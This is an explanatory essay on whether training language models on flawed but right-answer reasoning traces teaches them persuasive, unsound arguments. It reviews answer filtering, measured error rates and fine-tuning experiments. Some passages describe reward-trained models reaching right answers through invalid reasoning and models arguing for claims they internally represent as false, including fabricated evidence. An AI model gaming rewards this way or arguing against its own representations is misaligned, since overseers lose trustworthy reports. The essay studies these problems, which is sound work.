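# Could imitating flawed reasoning teach models to produce plausible but unsound arguments?

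## What the question asks

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On a hard question, most current models write intermediate steps before answering. The text between the question and the final answer is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Users first got traces by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the question. Developers now train models to write them unprompted, because splitting a problem into smaller parts often leads to more correct answers. People can also read the trace to check the model's work. An engineer can look for the step that went wrong, and a doctor can look at the grounds for a recommendation before acting on it.

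Models learn to write reasoning traces largely by imitating examples, and the examples contain mistakes. Some of the mistakes are obvious, but others appear in fluent, orderly prose that most readers would accept. A model that learns to write such prose, mistakes included, could produce persuasive but unsound arguments without anyone intending it.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of test questions about popular misconceptions, raised an earlier version of this worry. It distinguished two reasons why a model gives false answers. Sometimes the model has not learned its training text well enough, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1241 × 123, which is really 152,643. Sometimes it has learned the text well and repeats a false claim that people often write, such as that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis. Lin and colleagues called the second kind of answer an imitative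 falsehood and argued that better imitation should make such answers more common. They had short answers in mind, but the argument also applies to reasoning steps, because a model that imitates people is likely to reproduce a bad inference that people often write down.

### How models learn to write reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning is the form of imitation at issue. Developers collect questions paired with worked responses, and further training teaches an existing model to reproduce those responses token by token. For one example, the quantity that training tries to make small (the loss) is

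$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the example response, and p_θ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives each token after seeing the question and all the earlier tokens. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the loss and averages it over the whole dataset. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on training methods, explains that the sum usually leaves out the question's tokens, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds about 3. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the total, which makes the example's tokens more probable.

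That formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true. Suppose an example trace contains the sentence "the average speed of a trip is the mean of its speeds", which is false as a general rule, and the model gives the word "mean" a probability of 0.05 at that point. The word adds about 3 to the loss. A word with the same probability in a correct step would add the same amount, so the model reduces its loss as much by learning the wrong step as by learning the right one. A wrong step that the model gives a low probability even adds more to the loss than a right step that it already gives a high probability.

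*RASFT* (2026), which proposes a modified form of fine-tuning, says the standard objective treats every example trace as desired behaviour and imitates all its tokens uniformly. Developers can exclude errors from this imitation, but only if someone finds them first. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses training examples in which a wrong first attempt is followed by a critique and a correction, and it multiplies each term of the loss by a weight that is 0 for the wrong attempt and 1 for the rest. The wrong attempt stays in the model's context, but the model is not trained to predict it.

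(A loss that rewards copying a wrong step does not settle what the model will write on a new problem. The same parameters have to serve all the examples at once, and scattered errors may pull them in different directions while a repeated error pulls them in one. How this works out is a matter for experiment.)

Many of the worked responses now come from other models. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning of one model on text written by another, usually stronger, model. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes the version relevant here, in which a student model learns from a teacher's reasoning traces. Developers often keep a trace if its final answer is right, without checking the steps. This is called answer filtering, and it can let through flawed traces. A trace is flawed if it has at least one wrong or unsupported step, whether or not its final answer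 is right.

Reinforcement learning needs no example traces. The model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes training a model called R1-Zero this way. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's score with the group's average. The score depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was between the proper tags. The company deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning. Two attempts that reach the same right answer in the proper format therefore get the same score, even if one of them got there through a mistake. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that this kind of signal can strengthen bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning can also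 be combined with imitation, as when DeepSeek went on to distil several smaller models from the larger one.

### Four properties of a trace

Most tests of reasoning score whether the final answer is right, which is the easiest property of a trace to check. Three other properties concern the text between the question and the answer.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In one of its examples, the premises are that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. All three statements were true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid because the same reasoning would make anyone else who lived there a pope. A reader who checks only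 whether each sentence in a reasoning trace is true can therefore miss a step that does not follow. These definitions fit deduction best. In medicine or law, most steps make a conclusion likely rather than certain, so calling a trace unsound there means that some step lacks the support it needs.

A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It need not record every internal computation; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask only that it get the causally important parts right. They list soundness among their criteria for a faithful trace but concede that it isn't strictly required, since the model itself can reason incorrectly. It seems better not to require soundness, because we can then describe a trace as faithful but unsound when a model follows a bad rule and writes that rule down.

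Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, make a related distinction between a trace that the answer depends on and a trace that lets an outsider reach the same answer. A model can write checkable steps that had no effect on its answer, or rely heavily on steps too vague for anyone else to follow.

A reasoning trace is plausible to a given reader if that reader is inclined to accept it, whether or not it is sound. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and distinguish it from faithfulness, which many researchers had conflated with it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes an appearance of coherence and logical consistency, which seems to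 make it a property of the text alone. But the same trace can convince a hurried customer and not a mathematician, so plausibility depends on the reader. That reader may also be another model that grades the first one's work.

A trace can lack one of these properties and still have the others, as the table shows for a simple problem. A cyclist rides for one hour at 10 km/h and then for one hour at 20 km/h. What is the average speed of the whole ride? The answer is 15 km/h. The top trace has all four properties, and each of the others lacks exactly one.

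| What the model writes | Answer | Right? | Sound? | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10 km in the first hour and 20 km in the second make 30 km in 2 hours. 30 ÷ 2 = 15." | 15 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "10 km in the first hour and 20 km in the second make 30 km." | 30 | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| "The average speed of a trip is the mean of its speeds. (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 15." | 15 | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
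| The same text as in the top row, but the model took 15 from an answer key in the prompt. | 15 | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| "Σvt/Σt = (10·1 + 20·1)/(1 + 1) = 15." | 15 | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The trace that ends in 30 needs a word of defence, because a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. Its conclusion is true: the ride does cover 30 km. The question just asked for something else, and a reader who has lost sight of the question may not notice. (A purist could say that the trace silently assumes that 30 is what was wanted, and that this premise is false. Fair enough. A wrong answer at the end of sound steps always involves some slip of that kind between the argument and the question.)

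The answer-key case adapts an example from Barez and colleagues. They imagine a model calculating the perimeter of a triangle from a prompt that contains a wrong sum. The model copies the wrong total into its last step without mentioning where it came from. If the key is correct, the copying causes no visible error, and rereading would not reveal it. The line of symbols at the bottom of the table is implausible only to a reader who cannot follow the notation. Something similar happens in practice. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

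The trace that uses the mean of the speeds matters most here. Its rule gives the right answer only because both parts of the ride last equally long. If the cyclist instead covered 20 km at each speed, the ride would take three hours and the average would be 40 ÷ 3, or about 13.3 km/h, but the rule would still give 15. Answer filtering would keep the original trace as a good example. A student model that learned the rule from it would then write a confident, readable and wrong argument about the changed problem, and that argument would be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

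Each property needs its own test. A program can compare final answers with a key. Testing soundness requires checking the steps, and testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model, for instance by cutting a trace short and seeing whether the answer changes. Testing plausibility requires readers, but their judgements cannot replace the other tests. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who judge an explanation by reading it are measuring its plausibility. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not match how the program made the prediction. They suggest this may be the worst case. They also argue that faithfulness should be graded by degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will be unfaithful in some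 respect.

### The worry as a chain of links

"Imitating flawed reasoning makes models persuasive and wrong" is too large a claim to test in one go. It breaks into smaller ones:

1. Flawed traces enter the training data.
2. A model that trains on them reproduces their flaws on new problems, and not merely their tone and layout.
3. The written steps stop driving the answer, so that the trace becomes a story told alongside it.
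4. The habit spreads to tasks that the flawed examples never touched.
5. Overseers, the people or models who judge whether an output is acceptable, accept the result.

The worry weakens if any of these assumptions fails, though not always by the same amount. If developers could keep flawed reasoning traces out of the training data, models would have no bad reasoning to imitate, and only reinforcement learning could still cause the problem. If models copied the layout of flawed traces but not their errors, the damage would be slight. If overseers reliably caught bad steps, those steps would not mislead anyone for long, however many a model wrote.

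The link between the written steps and the answer is less straightforward. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) contrasts stepwise reasoning, in which the model works from one written step to the next, with skip-step reasoning, in which it jumps over a step. When a model reasons stepwise, a careful reader can find the mistake in a bad argument. When it skips steps, a flaw in the text may not explain the answer, and correcting the text may not correct the answer. If the steps and the answer are disconnected in this way, the worry remains in a milder form, because the model would still argue unsoundly but readers could see the unsound argument.

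The size of the problem depends on how far bad reasoning spreads beyond the topics in the training examples. A model that argues badly only about average speeds is a minor problem. Researchers take wider spread seriously because of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. Whether ordinary flawed reasoning can cause it is a separate question from whether deliberately harmful examples can.

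### Error and knowing falsehood

A model that states the false rule about average speeds may have absorbed it, so that nothing inside the model marks the rule as false. Or the model may represent the correct rule internally and still produce arguments for the false one. Its output can look identical in both cases.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty in language models, distinguishes inaccuracy from lying. A model is inaccurate if what it believes is false. It lies if it states something different from what it believes and intends the receiver to believe the statement. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is open to dispute, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

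To apply that standard to the cyclist case, we can simply ask the model, in a fresh conversation, whether the average speed of a trip is always the mean of its speeds. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that learn to win arguments. It asks a model, outside the debate, whether the evidence supports a claim the model fabricated, then asks again with the model back in its role as persuader. The model may recognise the fabrication in both settings, in neither, or only outside the persuader role.

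A contradiction between the two settings still does not prove that a model lies. A student can know a rule and misapply it in the middle of a calculation, and a model might do the same. Fine-tuning on a false trace also directly raises the probability of the false words, whatever else the model represents, so a model's statements can contradict its beliefs without any intent. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 report on AI systems and lying, similarly predicts that a system trained by reinforcement learning will produce falsehoods that are rewarded, possibly with little understanding of what it means for a statement to be false. "Argues for what it internally represents as false" is therefore a safer description than "lies".

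Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, draw the same distinction in terms of training. False examples might teach a model dishonesty, meaning behaviour that it represents as sneaky or against the rules. Or they might teach it a faulty procedure for getting from a certain kind of question to a false statement, which the model does not represent as deceptive. Which of these it learns may affect how broadly the damage generalises. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tie the risk to whether the model still represents the truth while it asserts the falsehood.

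How to catch the bad argument also depends on whether the model represents the mean-of-speeds rule as false. If it does, a neutral question might expose the conflict with its argument, as might a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. If the model has simply learned the wrong rule, there is no conflict, and asking it again will probably produce the same mistake, just as well written. Somebody then has to check the steps or the answer against something outside the model.

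## How flawed reasoning gets into training data

Developers rely on answer filtering largely to save work. Checking a competition-level solution line by line takes time and mathematical training, and a training set may need thousands of solutions.

### Keeping whatever ends in the right answer

Chandra and colleagues followed the usual procedure when they built their training sets. They started from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open model from Google, wrote 64 solutions to each problem, with enough randomness that the solutions differed. A program then compared each final answer with the key and sorted the solutions into right and wrong. Gemma reached the right answer at least once on 5,809 of the problems. For each of those, the researchers picked one right-answer solution at random, and smaller models learned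 to reproduce the chosen solutions through supervised fine-tuning. (The team also trained models on the wrong-answer solutions, which developers normally throw away, and found that the models could still gain accuracy from them.)

STaR, a 2022 method, trains a model on its own reasoning. As Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) describe it in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, the model writes a rationale for each question, and developers fine-tune it on the rationales that led to the right answer. When an attempt fails, STaR gives the model the right answer as a hint and lets it try again. The model is then arguing for a conclusion it already has, so almost any argument will pass the check. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, a 2023 method, dropped the hints and sampled many varied attempts instead. Lee and colleagues object that both methods can teach a model flawed patterns of reasoning.

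Chandra and colleagues trace answer filtering from STaR to DeepSeek-R1 and describe it as a standard way to build widely used reasoning datasets.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only answers applies the same test, though nobody stores the traces. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, write the expected reward as roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \approx \alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$$

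where α is the chance that the model reasons validly and ε is the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. (The formula assumes that valid reasoning always gets there.) Training can raise this total by raising α, which is what developers want. It can also do so by raising ε, so that bad reasoning lands on the right answer more often. The second route pays most when α is small, because ε is multiplied by 1 − α.

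### How much gets through

The flawed share of the kept traces depends on three numbers. Let q be the share of sampled traces that are sound, s the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and ℓ the chance that a flawed one does, which we can call the lucky rate. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{right answer}) = \frac{\ell(1-q)}{sq + \ell(1-q)}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of all samples that are flawed and lucky, and the bottom is the share that pass the filter for any reason. Suppose that sound traces reach the right answer 95% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how the formula behaves. Here is what happens to 1,000 samples on an easier problem and on a hard one:

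| | Easier problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sound traces sampled | 600 | 100 |
| Sound traces kept (95%) | 570 | 95 |
| Flawed traces sampled | 400 | 900 |
| Flawed traces kept (20%) | 80 | 180 |
| Total kept | 650 | 275 |
| **Flawed share of kept traces** | **12%** | **65%** |

In both columns, the filter keeps a flawed trace about a fifth as often as a sound one (0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.21). That is enough on the easier problem, where flawed traces were already a minority. On the hard problem, the model wrote nine flawed traces for every sound one, so nearly two flawed traces remain for every sound one after filtering.

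Drawing more samples doesn't help. It leaves the expected flawed share for any given problem where it was, and it brings in problems that the model cannot really solve. Even at a lucky rate of 2%, 64 flawed attempts will include at least one right answer almost three times in four, and the problem then enters the training set with nothing but flawed traces to represent it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, saw something like this in a small model that they had trained with answer-only rewards. They let it try each problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, up to 1,024 times. It produced at least one right answer with acceptable reasoning on only 26.7% of the problems, and they report a gap of 31.2 percentage points between that measure and the one that counts answers alone. (Another model, Gemini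 2.5 Pro, judged the reasoning.)

Reinforcement learning can also give hard problems more weight. The common algorithm that Ye and colleagues describe takes each attempt's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 15 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about a quarter. If only one is right, it gets a weight of nearly 4, about fifteen times as much, even though a lone success on a hard problem is the most likely to be luck.

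All of this assumes a fixed lucky rate, but the rate may fall on hard problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are difficult to hit by accident. If the lucky rate in the hard case were 2% instead of 20%, the flawed share of the kept traces would drop from 65% to about 16%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, by contrast, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained partly by reinforcement learning on such questions, reports that a completely illogical chain of reasoning can still end in the right letter.

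Models may remember answers, so a long list of possible answers offers less protection than it seems to. Mang and colleagues made their model answer competition problems without any reasoning and looked at its 64 likeliest answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems where the model's written solution had contained what they call a miracle step, a jump to the correct result with no derivation, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions with right answers. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers in its original training, though they concede that the evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, the lucky rate can stay high even on very hard problems that are well known.

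### A right total from a wrong count

One solution that passed the filter in Chandra and colleagues' pipeline is to the problem of counting the ways a student can choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if the four must include English and at least one mathematics course.

The answer is 9. With both mathematics courses, there are three choices for the remaining place. With Algebra alone, there are three ways to pick two of the other subjects, and with Geometry alone there are three more.

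Gemma's solution also adds three threes. It correctly counts the choices with English, Algebra and Geometry. It then counts those with English, Algebra "and another math course", and those with English, Geometry "and another math course". But Algebra and Geometry are the only mathematics courses, so it has counted the same three choices three times. It never counts the six choices with only one mathematics course. If the list also included Music, the right answer would be 16, but this method would give 12.

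Another of Gemma's solutions to the same problem divided the cases correctly but counted 6 ways to pick two subjects from three instead of 3, and ended at 15. Answer filtering discards that solution and keeps the one with the triple counting, although a student model would probably learn more from the discarded one.

Chandra and colleagues also read some traces that reached the right answer by hand, ten from Gemma and ten from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba). They judged four of the Gemma traces and two of the Qwen traces to be fundamentally flawed. The 95% confidence intervals for the true rates run from about 12% to 74% for Gemma and from about 3% to 56% for Qwen. The check shows that flawed traces get through, but the samples are too small to establish how often, or whether Gemma is worse than Qwen.

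### Larger counts

Estimating rates requires larger samples. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics found the earliest wrong step in solutions by twelve open models. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked olympiad-style solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with answer-based rewards. Ye and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge the responses with right answers among 2,000 samples from a Qwen mathematics model. The most recent count, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), combined physicists' and models' judgements of solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test.

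| Source | Problems | Right-answer traces with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | grade-school maths | 3.5% of 200 |
| Zheng and colleagues | MATH | 18.8% of 500 |
| Zheng and colleagues | OlympiadBench | 32.2% of 500 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% of 500 |
| Guo and colleagues | olympiad-style maths | 50.4% of 117 |
| Ye and colleagues | maths | 26.3% (number of right answers not given) |
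| Yeadon and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam physics | 15.6% of 154 |

The four rows from Zheng and colleagues are the best evidence that hard problems are the worst case, because the annotation rules stayed the same while the difficulty rose. Their rates may be too low. They dropped about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed on a verdict, and these could include solutions that every expert considered wrong, if the experts disagreed about where the first error was. Guo and colleagues found the most extreme example of the same pattern. None of the 13 right answers that models gave to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning behind it.

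Guo and colleagues' counts also come closest to covering a training set in actual use. They include 52 right-answer solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, an NVIDIA dataset reportedly used for supervised fine-tuning. About 42% of these solutions were flawed. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% were flawed, but their results table lists 57.7% as the sound share. The table must be correct, because only its figure fits their overall total.

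Current frontier models do better than the older rows might suggest. Yeadon and colleagues found errors in 24 of 154 right-answer traces, but in only two of those did the argument supporting the answer fail. In eight, the model abandoned the faulty line of thought or repaired the error. Seven contained a false side remark, and seven contained a calculation error that could not change the result. In one of the two serious cases, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the *amplitude* goes down and answered "down", which is also true of the frequency. The contrast with the olympiad figures is partly due to different definitions of an error. Guo and colleagues counted guesses and logical gaps, while Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error merely because the model left it unsupported.

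The kind of error that gets into training data matters as much as the number of errors. A student model that imitates a mistake followed by its correction might even pick up a useful habit. Other flaws are rules that happen to work on one problem but aren't valid in general. Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws behind their model's right answers into six kinds. The most common (34 of 131) was performing an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x before ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, similar to cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

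The error rates are even less certain outside mathematics. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning traces that a DeepSeek teacher model wrote for medical exam questions in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. A judge model marked 17.3% of the teacher's steps as wrong, but a clinical expert, working blind on a much smaller sample, marked only 2.4%. Jiang and colleagues treat the judge's percentages as useful for comparing models, not as true error rates.

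### Other ways in

Human writing also contains errors, even where people have tried hard to avoid them. When Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions, they found 16 official answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. A wrong answer key is worse for answer filtering than no key, because the filter then rejects sound traces and keeps those that reach the same wrong answer.

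Some researchers deliberately use weak teachers because traces from the strongest models are expensive to collect. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small models write solutions for larger students to imitate. Their smallest teacher solved only 32.2% of a standard set of MATH problems. They kept all of a teacher's traces in one version, only those with right answers in another, and only those with wrong answers in a third. A weak teacher lowers q in the formula above, so its right-answer traces are likely to be worse than a strong teacher's on the same problems.

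A student model's output can later be used to train another model. On questions that Jiang and colleagues' student model answered correctly both before and after it learned from the DeepSeek traces, the judge marked 22.1% of its steps as wrong before and 37.5% after. Training data made by keeping only the trained student's correct answers would still contain this noisier reasoning.

Researchers also produce bad reasoning on purpose, so that they can control how much of it the training data contains. Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma for completely flawed solutions and mixed them with solutions that reached the right answer, with the flawed ones making up 25% to 100% of the data. One of the problems says that 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons and asks how many lemons 4 gallons take. The answer is 3. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4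 and arrives at 9.26 lemons. When a supposedly flawed solution ended in the right answer, the researchers replaced it with one that did not. Their planted examples therefore differ from the flawed traces that pass an answer filter, which all end in the right answer and often, like the course count, look much like a correct solution. A model might be unaffected by the planted examples and still learn from the flawed traces that pass the filter.

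## What wrong steps do to a model's accuracy

Fine-tuning a model on reasoning traces that end in wrong answers often makes its own answers more accurate. Several research teams have found this since early 2025, mostly in mathematics. The gain is usually smaller than with traces that have correct answers, and accuracy falls if the reasoning is bad enough.

In most of these experiments, "wrong" refers only to the final answer. A long trace can have forty good steps and one bad one, so traces with wrong answers may still contain a lot of correct reasoning.

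### Wrong digits and broken order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces that reached the right answers to maths problems. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The researchers then damaged the traces in various ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged set. They also trained a copy on about 4,600 traces in which QwQ had reached a wrong answer. The table gives average scores on four sets of maths problems.

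| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model as it was) | 54.2% |
| Right answers, undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Right answers, 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| Right answers, 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Right answers, all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Right answers, all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Right answers, all steps deleted except the final write-up | 49.5% |
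| Right answers, all steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5% |

(Li and colleagues print 56.7% for the model as it was, but its four scores average 54.2%. On the printed figure, shuffled steps seem to hurt the model slightly. On the corrected one, they help slightly.)

The copy trained only on wrong-answer traces scored within about three points of the copy trained only on right-answer ones. That gap may be noise, because one of the four tests, AIME 2024, has just 30 problems, and three of them account for 2.5 points of the gap. The model still gained almost eight points when trained on traces with 70% of the digits randomised, which produces lines such as "1 + 1 = 3".

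Disrupting the order of the steps reduced accuracy much more. The swapped-in steps all came from traces with right answers, and each made sense by itself, but they often belonged to a different kind of problem, such as a counting step in the middle of a geometry proof. Training on these traces left the model worse than it was before training. The copy trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

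Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content has little effect, but they count whether each step follows from the ones before it as part of structure. That is a large part of what makes an argument sound, and in their wrong-answer traces the steps still followed from one another for most of the trace. The version published in November 2025, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, makes a weaker claim about the damage, which is that structurally broken examples bring smaller gains or make the model worse.

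### Model-written errors against human solutions

Chandra and colleagues compared wrong-answer traces with solutions that people had written and checked. They trained three small models on human solutions, on wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT and on right-answer traces from the same model. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown, a number puzzle for which no human solutions were available. These are the best scores that each model reached during training, as fractions of 1:

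| Test | Model | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
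| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Models trained on wrong-answer traces scored higher than those trained on human solutions in seven of the nine comparisons. The two exceptions are Qwen's maths scores. Qwen already scored 0.53 on MATH500 and 0.69 on GSM8K before this training, so it had little to gain.

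Taking the best score from each training run overstates typical accuracy, and averages can rank the training data differently. Llama averaged 0.15 on MATH500 with wrong-answer traces and 0.17 with human solutions, the reverse of their order in the table. Gemma's result is firmer. The team repeated its MATH500 training with five random seeds and got averages of 0.162 for human solutions, 0.183 for wrong-answer traces and 0.223 for right-answer traces, with confidence intervals that don't overlap.

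Human solutions were also a weak baseline here. Without any fine-tuning, Gemma scored 0.17 on MATH500 and Llama 0.19 when the prompt included four worked examples, and fine-tuning on thousands of human solutions did not improve on those scores. The comparison is therefore at least as much evidence that these models learned little from the human solutions as that they learned a lot from the wrong ones.

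The advantage of training on right-answer traces is clearest in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine three or four given numbers to hit a target, such as making 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. One right-answer trace finds 86 − 50 + 63 − 42. A wrong-answer trace for the same puzzle includes 63 − 6 as a possible route, but it never produces a 6 and ends with an expression that equals 31. Before training, all three models scored zero, or between 0.06 and 0.16 with four worked examples in the prompt. Training on wrong-answer traces raised those scores, but Gemma scored more than twice as high with right-answer traces as with wrong-answer ones.

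### When every step is wrong

Chandra and colleagues tested traces with hardly any good reasoning by using their planted solutions, like the one that brought a square root into a lemonade recipe. They had asked for invented formulas and incorrect reasoning in every step of these solutions. Gemma-2-2B learned from each mixture of these fully flawed traces and traces with right answers.

| Share of fully flawed traces | MATH500 accuracy | Change from human solutions (0.17) |
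|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.23 | +0.06 |
| 25% | 0.18 | +0.01 |
| 50% | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| 75% | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 100% | 0.08 | −0.09 |

Having fewer good traces to learn from could explain some of this decline, but it can't explain the bottom row. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.12 before training with no examples in its prompt, so training on fully flawed traces made it less accurate than it had been.

Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces gave an accuracy of 0.19, slightly higher than training on the mixture with 25% flawed traces. Wrong-answer traces were therefore much more useful as training data than traces in which every step is invented. Chandra and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with flawed traces that reach the correct answer, which answer filtering keeps.

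### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wrong traces can also come from a weak teacher. Yuan and colleagues measured how much a stronger student can learn from such a teacher. Their teachers were small Qwen models already trained with reinforcement learning, and the scores are averages over five tests.

| Student | Teacher size (parameters) | Before training | Wrong answers only | All traces | Right answers only |
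|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 billion | 30.71% | 43.77% | 45.57% | 50.76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7 billion | 35.91% | 50.28% | 50.02% | 53.18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14 billion | 38.92% | 55.94% | 58.73% | 59.83% |

Training the 7B student only on wrong-answer traces raised its accuracy by 13 points, about two thirds of the gain from right-answer traces. About a third of those 13 points come from GPQA, a science test with four options per question. The student scored 14% on it before training, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and 36% afterwards. A score that far below chance suggests the student often failed to give a usable answer before training, so some of its gain may have come from learning to finish a response properly.

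The same student's score on the MATH test fell from 60.2% to 52.0% when it trained on all the traces from a very weak teacher, with half a billion parameters, but rose to 69.2% when it trained only on that teacher's traces with right answers. Filtering by answer made this teacher's traces useful for training, even though it lets through flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

However, a less accurate teacher produced a better student. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 27.5% on problems from the AMC, an American school competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training scored 42.5%. Yet the small teacher's student scored 71.2% on the MATH test, compared with 67.2% for the larger model's student. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small teacher's tendency to write out explicit steps.

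### Ten examples

A model that improves after seeing only a handful of examples can hardly have learned much mathematics from them. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on sets of ten examples chosen to suit each test. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 37.8% over five maths tests.

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
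| Worked solutions, right answers | 64.0% |
| Worked solutions, wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Worked solutions, steps shuffled | 52.4% |
| Worked solutions, garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Worked steps with mismatched solutions | 46.7% |
| Right answers with no working | 8.3% |

In a related test on four of the benchmarks, using more training data did not raise average accuracy. Ten examples from each part of the training collection gave an average of 65.3%, while larger sets of up to 2,500 from each part gave at most 64.2%.

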